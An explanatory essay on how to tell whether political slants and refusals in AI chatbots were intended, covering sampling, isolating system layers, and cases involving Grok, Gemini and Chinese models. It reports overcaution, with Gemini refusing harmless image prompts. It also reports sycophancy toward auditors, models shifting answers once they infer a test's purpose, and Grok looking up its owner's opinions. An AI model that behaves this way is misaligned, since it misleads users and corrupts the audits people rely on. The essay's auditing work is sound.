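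Skeptics exaggerated too. Kessler concluded that the matter "cannot be easily resolved", but the Outside the Beltway post about his article has "Debunked" in its headline and "likely untrue" just below it. Within one year, three accounts presented the same evidence as a revelation, an open question and a debunked myth, and only Kessler's described his search of the sources.

Campanella told Newsday that what Buttigieg said about racism in American highways was "essentially true", but that "classism" was the more accurate word. Cities have to pay market value for expressway land, so planners build where land is cheap, which is often where poor immigrants and people of color live. He named Scandinavian, Italian, Puerto Rican and Jewish neighborhoods that New York's expressways had wrecked. A planner who only wanted to save money could do all this damage without targeting anyone, and it would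 be hard to tell from a map of the routes whether he was a bigot. History News Network's *Robert Moses is Dead* argues that turning Moses into a bogeyman keeps planners from understanding racism, and routing expressways through cheap land is a good example of what they might miss.

### What a charge of intent needs

A charge of intent should have a source close to the decision. Shapiro was close, but a written order from 1925 would have been better evidence, and so would a second engineer who had heard the order. For an AI model, the equivalent might be the instructions a company gave to the people who rated the model's answers, or an account from someone who was present when the company wrote them. Examining the finished model from outside is more like using Koppelman's yardstick. It can show that something is odd and worth investigating, but evidence of the reason has to come from elsewhere.

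An argument that a design is unusual also needs a fair baseline. The comparison should include whatever the designer was copying, and the investigator should measure everything the same way. The difference must also be large enough to matter for the supposed purpose. Bridges a foot lower than their neighbors are suspicious only if that foot would have stopped a bus, so the investigator should find out how tall the buses were before drawing a conclusion.

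Rival explanations are most useful when they make different predictions. Wanting to save money and wanting to keep people out both predict low bridges, so another low bridge won't help us choose between them. A low bridge where a high one would have cost no more would count against the money explanation. A memo asking for more clearance, with no mention of passengers, would count against the claim of deliberate exclusion. It is best to work out such tests before looking at the results, because otherwise nearly any finding can seem to fit the explanation one already prefers.

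Effect and motive need separate evidence. The railway Joerges cited and the printed timetable could show at most that the bridges failed to keep people away, but the bridges could still have been built for that purpose. Equally, showing that a design did great harm doesn't show that anybody wanted the harm. So neither a company accused of bias nor its critics can use the number of affected users to settle whether the bias was intentional.

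Finally, someone has to trace each claim to its origin, both to catch errors like Newsday's and to count the witnesses. To illustrate Moses's contempt for ordinary people, Joerges cites the journalist George DeWan, who was quoting Caro, who was quoting Shapiro, who was recalling what his friend Frances Perkins had told him. The story names a different writer and a different witness, but it isn't independent evidence about Moses's character, because it reached Caro through the same engineer who told him about the bridges. If Shapiro's memory was unreliable, both stories are in doubt.

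## Checking that the behavior is real and finding its source

Before asking about anyone's motives, an investigator has to show that the behavior recurs and then find which layer of the system produces it. Lee Koppelman could check a bridge with a yardstick because its height didn't change, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its developer can replace it overnight.

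### How many runs are enough

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A screenshot of a shocking reply shows that the model can produce it, provided nobody edited the image or cropped out an earlier message that provoked it. The screenshot doesn't show how often the model replies that way, because people seldom post ordinary replies. To estimate the rate, an investigator has to send the same prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and count the shocking replies.

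Suppose a model gives a slanted answer 5% of the time, and someone suspects that an update has raised this to 10%. With 30 runs of each version, we would expect one or two slanted answers from the old version and three from the new one. But luck matters a great deal with numbers this small. The old version would give as many slanted answers as the new one, or more, about 31% of the time. The usual formula for the number of runs needed is:

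n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of runs for each version, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 5% and 10%, n is about 430, or 860 runs in total. Telling 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 runs of each version. A handful of clean replies is also weak evidence that the behavior is absent, since a behavior with a 5% rate has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs.

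Repeating one prompt only measures how a model responds to that prompt. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked four models 4,442 questions of the form "choose a random butterfly", 30 times each, and then put each question in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. An early post-trained version of Olmo 3 chose the monarch butterfly every time when asked directly and in 93% of the new settings. The same model chose 42 as a random number in 73% of direct runs but only 13% of the reworded ones. Across the four models, which included Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, only about a quarter of such strong preferences persisted when the questions were reworded.

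Models' political answers may be more consistent than their choices of butterfly. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reworded the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, by machine-translating them into German and back. Models' answers to the old and new wordings correlated at 0.79 to 0.97. This is reassuring, but the correlations would be just as high if the new wording had moved every answer one step to the right.

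Asking about a neutral topic as a control shows whether the behavior depends on the topic. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) asked DeepSeek R1 to comment on 646 sensitive social issues "in China", and used a separate set of topics, with no country named, as a baseline. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used pineapple on pizza as its neutral topic. Google's Gemma model refused to take a position in all 900 of its answers about abortion, but in only 27% of its answers about pizza, so it doesn't avoid opinions in general. Timoneda concludes that developers choose political restraint. The control doesn't quite establish this, because general caution learned in post-training could make a model refuse to take a position on abortion without anyone having written a rule about it.

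Finally, the investigator should save the exact model version, the date, the settings and the whole conversation. Timoneda tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and later could no longer query it. Without his saved conversations, he would have had nothing to compare with the next version.

### Tests that shape their own results

Many claims about a model's politics come from multiple-choice quizzes. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to pick an option, and different ones again when they could answer at length. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds that models, like some survey respondents, may tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown.

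A forced choice can produce a score even when there is hardly any choice to measure. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked models which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in a dispute, allowing only A or B as answers. The raw version of Mistral, a French model, gave A and B a combined probability of 0.04%, so its "preference" between countries came from a tiny fraction of what it might have written. They reported this figure and flagged their conclusions about Mistral. Many researchers running quiz-based studies would not have known to do this. They also asked which country had behaved *less* justifiably, since a real preference should reverse the answer. Only 31 of their 79 scenarios passed this check consistently enough to go into the main analysis.

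A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models three standard political questionnaires and varied only what the asker said about themselves. They concluded from 30,990 responses that these tests partly measure how models adjust their answers to suit whoever seems to be asking. Leaving out the asker's identity doesn't solve this, because a model may still infer what sort of person gives political questionnaires.

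Stating the purpose of a test can have a similar effect. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate the mood of companies' earnings calls. In half the runs, an extra sentence said that the score would later help predict stock returns. For months before the model's knowledge cutoff, the gap in returns between the stocks with the highest and lowest scores was 1.07% a month without the sentence and 1.55% with it. For later months, the gaps were almost identical, at 2.24% and 2.27%. The extra sentence apparently pulled the scores toward what the model already knew about how the stocks had done, without making it any better at reading the calls.

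In another version of the paper, Cao and colleagues report that unintended hints earlier in a conversation can have the same effect. They studied one small model doing financial work, so we can't infer from their figures how much the sentence "this is a test for racial bias" would change an answer about hiring. But an auditor can easily measure this by running the test with and without that sentence.

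### Asking a model about its instructions

When a chatbot behaves strangely, users often ask it why. A model can copy out its system prompt because that text comes before the conversation in its input. It has no comparable record of its training or its developers' discussions, so its explanation of those is just more generated text. If a suspicious user asks "who told you to say that?", the model may confess simply because a confession fits the question.

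Even when a model recites a system prompt, the prompt may not be its own. In July 2025 someone got Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok 4, to print what looked like its system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that the model might instead have found ordinary Grok 4's prompt by searching the web, and concluded that outsiders couldn't tell which had happened. A recited prompt is more believable if the model produces the same words in many new conversations with search switched off, and more believable still if those words match a file that the company has published.

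### Isolating the layer

Once the investigator has confirmed the behavior, they change one layer at a time and repeat the test. A programming interface, or API, helps because it lets software send prompts to a model without going through the consumer app.

| Contrast | If the behavior appears on one side only | If it appears on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| App and API | Something in the app contributes, such as its prompt, filter or search tool | The app's own additions are not the sole source |
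| With and without the system prompt | The prompt contributes | The behavior does not need the prompt |
| Before and after an update | Something that changed at that time contributes | The update did not create the behavior |
| Base and post-trained weights | Post-training created or removed it | The behavior was there before post-training |

DeepSeek R1 shows why someone should run these comparisons. CSET attributed the model's political refusals to an external filter because it understood that they disappeared in downloaded copies. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that the refusals persisted in downloaded copies, so the filter can't have been the only source. There does seem to be a filter as well. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports that DeepSeek's API sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which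 looks like the work of a separate program. An API therefore doesn't always show how the model itself would respond. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar errors from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and warns that tests run only through online services may not separate the effects of a filter from those of the model.

Comparing weights from before and after post-training requires the developer to publish both. Bladon and Bent made this comparison for seven model families. Alibaba's raw Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, while its chat version favored China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect from its maker's home country. But only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China, and one supposedly raw model, GLM 4, behaved as if it had already had some post-training. Bladon and Bent also can't rule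 out that raw models have preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal.

Other work traces political leanings further back. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that the stances in training data correlate strongly with models' behavior, even in most raw models. The two results concern different subjects, so both may be right. The source may also depend on how robust a behavior is. Vo and colleagues followed Olmo 3 through four stages of training, and the share of questions with a strongly preferred answer rose from 17.8% to 51.5%. The share whose preferred answer also stayed the same when the question was reworded rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. An investigator who didn't reword the questions would have traced about two thirds of the final model's strong preferences to post-training, although post-training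 added less than a quarter of those that held up under rewording.

As with the hiring results, a bias that comes from post-training need not be deliberate. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers from two groups, mixed in known proportions. On questions covered by the training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the mixture. A company that unknowingly collected slightly more examples from one side could therefore end up with a model that leans noticeably toward that side.

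Outsiders can rarely make all four comparisons for a commercial chatbot because they usually have only the public replies, the company's explanation, and perhaps a published prompt.

### Grok and "white genocide", May 2025

For a few hours on May 14, 2025, Grok kept telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one such reply, to a baseball podcast that had asked for Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics.

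The replies about South Africa were public, so anyone could confirm them. They appeared even when users asked about baseball, which rules out the users' wording as the cause. The most likely source was a new instruction to the model, because the replies began suddenly and ended within hours. A company can't retrain a model that fast, although it could switch to another version and back.

xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division, said the same. Its statement, as quoted by VentureBeat, put an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy. BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that an employee made the change and that it skipped the normal code review. The hour, the missing authorization and the skipped review all rest on xAI's word. According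 to Neowin, Grok had reportedly said that it was under instructions to address the subject. That turned out to fit xAI's account, but it would have been poor evidence without it.

Three months earlier, in February, users reading Grok's prompt found a line telling it to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that the xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the line, blamed an employee who had added it without asking, and said Musk was not involved. Users could at least read that instruction for themselves, whereas the May statement described an instruction without quoting it.

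Gizmodo wrote that xAI's answers "just leave us with more questions", above all about who had made the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't say what had happened to those responsible, and The Decoder (2025) wrote that xAI had not said whether the same change explained replies in which Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) mentions that Musk was born and raised in South Africa, which may make readers suspect him. An employee acting alone, perhaps hoping to please him, could also have picked the topic.

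Someone almost certainly intended these replies, but only xAI's access logs and internal messages could show whether that person had the authority to make the change.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

In its statement about the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, which gave outsiders more evidence to examine two months later. On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". PolitiFact reports that over that weekend xAI added lines to the published prompt telling Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By the morning of July 8, Fortune (2025) had reported complaints that Grok had moved to the right. That same day, Grok made antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR reports that xAI removed the directive that day.

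Many observers blamed the "politically incorrect" line, as does The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. xAI instead blamed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. In its account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. According to Dataconomy (2025), they included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". Those instructions would tend to make a bot sound extremist when replying to an extremist.

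Outsiders could read the lines added that weekend but not the code that restored the old instructions. They could still test xAI's account by checking when the posts appeared. If the weekend's lines were enough on their own, similar posts should have appeared before the night of July 7, because those lines had been live for days. If the old instructions were to blame, the posts should cluster within the 16 hours those instructions were active. A better test would be to run the same model on the same extremist posts with the weekend's lines, the old instructions, both, and neither, a few hundred times each. If the bot was running on Grok 3, only xAI could still do this, because outsiders can no longer query that model.

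xAI's later conduct fits its explanation to some extent. The Decoder reports that on July 15 it went back to a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers, which would have been reckless if it believed that this line had produced MechaHitler. (It may also have decided that the risk was worth taking.)

KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company's claim that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". That may be true of what changed that night, but a prompt can only draw out what a model is able to write. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he wasn't surprised by the posts, given that such models are first trained on unfiltered text from the internet.

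So the incident includes at least two results that should be judged separately. xAI wanted Grok to be blunter and to trust the media less, and it published its instructions to that effect. None of these sources shows that anyone wanted Grok to praise Hitler.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 in the same week, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up what Musk thought before giving an opinion. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

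Willison (2025) tested this with his own account, as he describes in *Grok*. He asked "Who do you support" in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". He also reports that another user saw Grok look for its own past statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you" to "who should one", Grok ran a broader set of searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. The Decoder reports that others found searches for Musk's views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. The behavior was real and occurred on several topics, but it depended on the wording, and nobody in these accounts measured how often it occurred.

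The search log was better evidence than a model's explanation of itself because it recorded what the product had looked up. Grok's remarks between the searches are less reliable. In one, quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, Grok wrote that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". This may reflect a company rule, but a model could also write it after guessing what was expected of it.

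Willison looked for such a rule. Grok readily recited its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. His best guess was that Grok had reasoned from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, and so looked for Musk's views when users asked for its own opinion. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended". The effect of changing "you" to "one" supports his view, since a rule about controversial topics should have applied to both versions.

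Four days later xAI gave almost the same explanation. It said the model reasons that an AI has no opinions of its own, then searches for what xAI or Musk has said so as to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to the prompt that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", and Willison (2025) linked to the published change.

The agreement between Willison and xAI is encouraging, though xAI could have read his post first. Outsiders could verify the searches, the recited prompt and the new line, but they couldn't inspect the post-training, where raters or rewards might have favored answers that agreed with Musk. If the new line stopped the searches, that would show that a prompt can suppress the habit, but not where the habit came from. A better test would be to tell the same model in its prompt that another company built it. If it then looked up that company's owner,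 xAI's explanation would be hard to doubt.

### Gemini's images, February 2024

In an older case, from February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Within days, Google stopped it from generating images of people. The company admitted that it had deliberately changed the model's behavior but denied wanting this result.

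Raghavan (2024), a Google executive, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the failure "wasn't what we intended." He said that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity, but the tuning didn't account for requests where a range made no sense. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google meant it to be and was refusing harmless prompts.

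Users could verify the pictures and the refusals, but they had only Google's word for what the tuning was meant to do. Google's explanation is, however, an admission as well as a defense. Raghavan doesn't say which part of the system Google tuned. The feature ran on a separate image model, Imagen 2, so "tuned" could mean that Google retrained something or that Gemini added words to users' requests. Sending the same requests directly to Imagen 2 would have helped to show which had happened.

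Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a clumsy attempt made in good faith. The Viking images don't help us choose between these explanations, because both sides agree that Google wanted more variety and neither has a reason why it would want absurd pictures. The refusals are more informative. If the model was just too cautious, it should have refused "a Black teacher" about as often as "a white teacher". If it refused mainly the second, the uneven caution would need an explanation, though the cause could still be uneven training examples rather than a decision. A few hundred paired requests would have measured the difference, but Google switched the feature off before anyone in these accounts had tried this.

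### Replaying Grok's old prompts

In 2025, The New York Times tested Grok's politics. According to The Decoder, reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with each system prompt that xAI had used at different times. The model stayed the same while the prompt changed, so retraining couldn't explain the differences in Grok's answers.

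With the May 16 prompt, Grok didn't pick a side when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* describes a steady trend since May, with one exception right after the MechaHitler posts. The reporters also tested a business version that runs without these prompts, and its answers were much more neutral.

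This is strong evidence that the prompts caused the shift. The Decoder goes further and attributes the slant to "deliberate editorial choices". For some answers there is good reason to agree. In one case Musk, who has authority over the model, announced a change before it happened. He objected to Grok's answer that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilization and said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

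But the Times also found that about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Musk was complaining at the time that Grok was too "woke", so he is unlikely to have wanted this. The same prompts apparently produced both the shift he had asked for and one he hadn't, which is a reason to judge intent from individual answers rather than the overall trend.

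*Don't Change My View* (2025) suggests a way to check whether tests like these can detect a slant. The researchers wrote a second version of Grok 4's published prompt with a conservative Christian slant, then tried their auditing method on both. Because they had added the slant themselves, they knew what the method should find.

Timoneda compared Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 by having users reveal their politics before asking about abortion. On his scale, 0 means that abortion should be illegal in all cases and 10 means that it should always be legal. When Grok 3 took a position, it mostly sided with the user, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still moved toward conservatives' views, averaging 0.8 with the strongest conservatives, but gave strong liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7. If refusals count as a neutral 5, the two releases average 5.10 and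 4.72, and the change nearly disappears. Some of the Grok 3 figures are based on only 20 or 30 answers, so their exact size is uncertain. Timoneda notes that the change matches Musk's public statements, but that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it or whether it was a side effect of another training decision.

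## Comparing the behavior with other developers' models

Another way to investigate a suspicious behavior is to check whether other companies' models share it. Miyazaki and Hall had five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI recommend parties to invented voters in a Japanese election, and collected 36,300 answers. When the voters held left-leaning views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties had identical positions on the issues. Someone who had tested only Grok might have suspected that xAI intended to favor the party. Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to the information environment, which is roughly the material about each party that is available for models to read.

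A feature that rivals' models share is weak evidence of any one developer's intent, because it would probably have appeared whatever that developer wanted. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that every developer who wants a left-leaning model gets one, and so do 90% of those who don't want one. Finding that a model leans left then multiplies the odds that its developer intended this by only about 1.1 (100 ÷ 90). If just 10% got one by accident, the same finding would multiply the odds by ten.

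This reasoning assumes that the developers have different aims, since companies that all wanted the same thing would also produce similar models. Developers also train on many of the same web pages, so ten models that behave alike are not ten independent pieces of evidence. A departure from the shared pattern is better evidence of intent, because what the companies have in common can't explain it. But a departure can also be accidental. For example, nobody wanted the goblins in the output of OpenAI's models, which presumably set those models apart from other developers' models.

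The comparison also has to be fair. Campanella compared Moses's bridges with those on the parkways that Moses had used as models. Language models should be matched on release date, size, language, training data and legal duties. Size can matter a great deal. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English. The answer in Chinese was more favorable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% of the time for the larger Claude Opus. Anyone comparing one company's small model with another's large one could mistake such a gap for a political choice.

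Training data is the hardest to match because developers seldom reveal it. Whether to compare developers with the same legal duties depends on the question. We should compare Chinese models with foreign ones to learn whether Chinese law makes models refuse to answer, but we should compare one Chinese developer's models with those of other Chinese developers to learn whether it went further than the law required.

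### The left lean of most chatbots

Researchers have studied political lean more than almost any other shared feature. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models seemed the furthest left, followed by xAI's. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

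xAI's position is the most useful of these results for judging intent. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, so if his company still ended up with a left-leaning model, a similar lean at OpenAI says little about what OpenAI wanted. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, found an even clearer example when he tested six models for The Washington Post. The right-wing social network Gab says it built its model, Arya, with "Christian values and conservative principles". Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one.

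The apparent size of the lean depends heavily on the test. The Post used the questions from the 2025 study but limited answers to 30 words, and a reporter sorted the answers by whether they argued the left's case, the right's or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers that argued only the left's case: 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

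*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes rerunning the test on two of these models. Its author got results close to the Post's with the original prompt, then relaxed the conditions one after another.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
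| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also left out | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, were those where the answer attributed to one side had less than 30% support in its own party. Even the harmless instruction "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to make answers more one-sided, though the effect was within the margin of error. This may be because the word "essay" leads a model to argue a case.

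GPT-5.5's score fell by four fifths, but it stayed above Claude's in every row. So the comparison between the two models held up much better than either model's score. A lean also remained under a stricter scoring method, which counted 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers as at least somewhat left of center, most of them only moderately so, and 15.8% of Claude's. (The judges were newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose models were on trial, although the author checked samples by hand.)

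The companies' own tests are less useful for comparison. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A model graded the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as expressing personal political opinions or covering only one side. The worst of OpenAI's older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal prompts biased the answers more than angry conservative ones did. But OpenAI tested no rivals, so its scores can't show whether its models are unusual. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so a rate for political answers alone would be more informative.

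In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave two Claude models and four from other developers 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for help from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both sides got equally good help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. However, Anthropic gave Claude a system prompt that told it to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences may affect the results, and GPT-5 might have done better with a similar prompt. The test is also too narrow to establish whether a model leans politically, because a model could write equally good essays for both parties and still favor one when a user asks what the country should do.

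### Where a shared lean might come from

The training data probably explains part of this behavior. In the open pretraining collections that Ceron and colleagues examined, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by roughly two to one or a little more. In one set of post-training examples, the ratio was over six to one (2.27% of documents against 0.36%). A developer could end up with such a ratio just by collecting what was available. These datasets are open, though, and the big companies' private ones may differ.

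The LessWrong post suggests other causes that would affect every developer. Models learn to rely on expert bodies, whose conclusions about vaccines or climate change sound left-wing in American politics. They also serve users worldwide, including in countries where conservatives support public health care. And developers work hardest at suppressing racist abuse, which on the web often appears alongside praise for right-wing politicians, so a model may learn to avoid ordinary conservative opinions too. These explanations are plausible but mostly untested, though the post cites an experiment in which reward models, which score answers during post-training, came to lean modestly left after researchers trained them only to favor true statements.

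Developers' own staff and raters are another possible cause of the lean. Most leading American labs are in the San Francisco Bay Area, and their employees are more liberal than the country as a whole. An employee who finds a left-leaning answer neutral may approve it, and so contribute to the lean without any political aim.

For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), researchers asked a range of models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models from different regions judged these figures differently, and American models differed from one another on matters related to progressive values. The paper concludes that a model's stance "appears to reflect the worldview of its creators". But a model can reflect its creators' worldview without their intending it, because a company's home country also affects its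 data, its raters and the laws it must obey. The paper also found that a single model's judgments changed with the language of the question, even though its creators were the same.

### Departures from the pattern

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports the results of political quizzes given to seven chatbots. Only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. All the developers faced the same shift, so it can't by itself explain why only Grok changed. Together with the Times's replay of Grok's old prompts, the quiz results are good evidence that xAI's own decisions changed Grok's politics.

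In the Post's test, Grok also took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights. The Decoder notes that this matches Musk's public stance and reads it as a sign that someone deliberately intervened on at least some topics. Ordinary training data would be unlikely to make a mostly left-leaning model lean right on the one subject its owner cares so much about. But this is one topic of about thirty, and The Decoder picked it out after seeing the results. Grok 4 had also looked up Musk's opinions before answering, which xAI described as unintended. A model that had learned to agree with Musk could give the same answer without a rule about trans rights. Testing subjects on which Musk disagrees with most conservatives would help distinguish these explanations. If Grok sided with him there too, a general tendency to agree with him would be more likely.

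Gemini differed from the other models by being balanced. It argued both sides in 93% of its answers and was the only model to offer a case for conquering territory. Google says it designed Gemini to give balanced responses that favor no ideology. The results fit that aim, and hardly anyone would dispute that Google intended them, so neutral behavior can be as intentional as slanted behavior.

Gemini also shows that a developer can largely avoid the left lean common in other models, which gives critics of the other companies a better argument than the lean alone. Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, writes that without better tools, technology executives are "effectively left to decide the ideological direction of these models themselves". On this view, a company that knows its model leans left and releases it anyway has made a political choice. The remedy also looks easy to apply. Westwood,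 Grimmer and Hall found that telling many models to be neutral produced answers that people considered less biased and of higher quality.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before correcting a lean. Hall himself says that on some matters of fact or principle, other things may outweigh looking neutral. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom Schaul interviewed, calls neutrality "only one of the values that we actually care about". Many people, for example, would think worse of a chatbot that argued for conquest.

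A company can choose to leave a known lean in place without having aimed for it. A company that weighed the downsides of correcting the lean and decided against it accepted a foreseen side effect, and one that never looked into a widely reported problem may have been negligent. A lean can also remain after a company has tried to correct it. Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has trained Claude toward traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, yet two years later Claude still gave one-sided answers in the Post's test.

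### Refusals in Chinese models

DeepSeek's models lean the same way as most other models on American politics. In the Post's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty, which China uses, so it is unlikely that anyone trained it to take that position deliberately. But Chinese models differ sharply from foreign ones on Chinese politics.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones, from 2023 and 2025, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, human rights reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. In most cases they asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of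 the time.

Pan and Xu then tested other explanations. If the Chinese models had only absorbed censorship from Chinese text, they should have refused far less often in English. All the models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were just less capable, or their makers were catering to users with different tastes, the gap between Chinese and American models should have been as wide on less sensitive questions. It was much narrower on 30 such questions about China.

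China's rules make these refusals much easier to interpret. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release, and 238 services completed registration in 2024. The internet regulator has also checked how models answer politically sensitive questions. During a 2025 campaign, it reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other firms were blocking politically sensitive content more effectively.

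No one found a written order behind Moses's bridges, but here the order is public, the models behave as it requires, and the regulator has described companies making the changes. A developer that trains its model to refuse in order to stay in business intends the refusals as a means, even if everyone on its staff dislikes the rule. Pan and Xu are more cautious and say that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the censorship. ChatGLM refused the least, and its tested version came out before the rules took effect, which fits their suspicion that regulation was the cause. But ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness.

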